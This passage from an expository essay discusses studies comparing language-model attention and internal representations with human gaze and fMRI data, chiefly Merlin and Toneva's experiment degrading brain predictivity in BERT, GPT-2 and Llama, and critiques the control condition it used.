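Kewenig and colleagues also recorded viewers' gaze by webcam and compared it with attention. In BLIP, another model of images and text, the correlation between attention in the best layer and where viewers looked was 0.27, not far below the average of 0.32 between viewers. But they tested the altered weights only against the ratings, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model needs human-like attention to make human-like predictions.

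### Making models worse at predicting the brain

If resemblance to the brain matters for language, removing it should make a model worse at language. In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, Merlin and Toneva (2026) trained versions of BERT, GPT-2 and a small Llama 3.2 to keep predicting words while their internal vectors became less useful for predicting brain activity. The fMRI recordings came from eight people who read a chapter of *Harry Potter* and six who read stories from a radio show. Control models went through the same training with the scans shuffled so that they no longer matched the text. Merlin and Toneva then tested all the models on more than 200 datasets covering grammar, meaning, reasoning and other skills.

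Overall, the models that had become worse at predicting the brain did worse than the controls. The difference was significant for BERT and Llama. For GPT-2, it just missed significance with the *Harry Potter* recordings (p = 0.055). With the radio stories, where the training had removed less of the resemblance, GPT-2's results were inconsistent. Averaged over all models, the differences within individual areas such as grammar or meaning were not significant. Merlin and Toneva also trained models to predict the recordings better, and these did better than the controls in every setting and better than the original models in most.

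Merlin and Toneva's evidence supports the conclusion that some of the information that helps predict brain activity also helps with language tasks. This is weaker than their own conclusion, that alignment with the brain is necessary for a model's linguistic competence. Suppose a brain region responds differently to nouns and verbs. To stop predicting that response, a model has to lose some of its information about the difference between nouns and verbs, so it will do worse on a grammar test. This would happen even if the brain and the model identified verbs in completely different ways.

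The same reasoning applies to reading times. A model trained to be useless for predicting them would have to lose information about word length and frequency, and it would probably get worse at language too. This would not show that the original model works like the brain, because a list of word frequencies also helps predict reading times.

Shuffled scans can't rule out this explanation, because they contain no information about the text for training to remove. A better control would remove just as much linguistic information, chosen without reference to the brain. If models that had lost the brain-related information still did worse than these control models, that information would be special in some way. Even then, the result would concern the models' internal vectors, since Merlin and Toneva did not examine attention weights.
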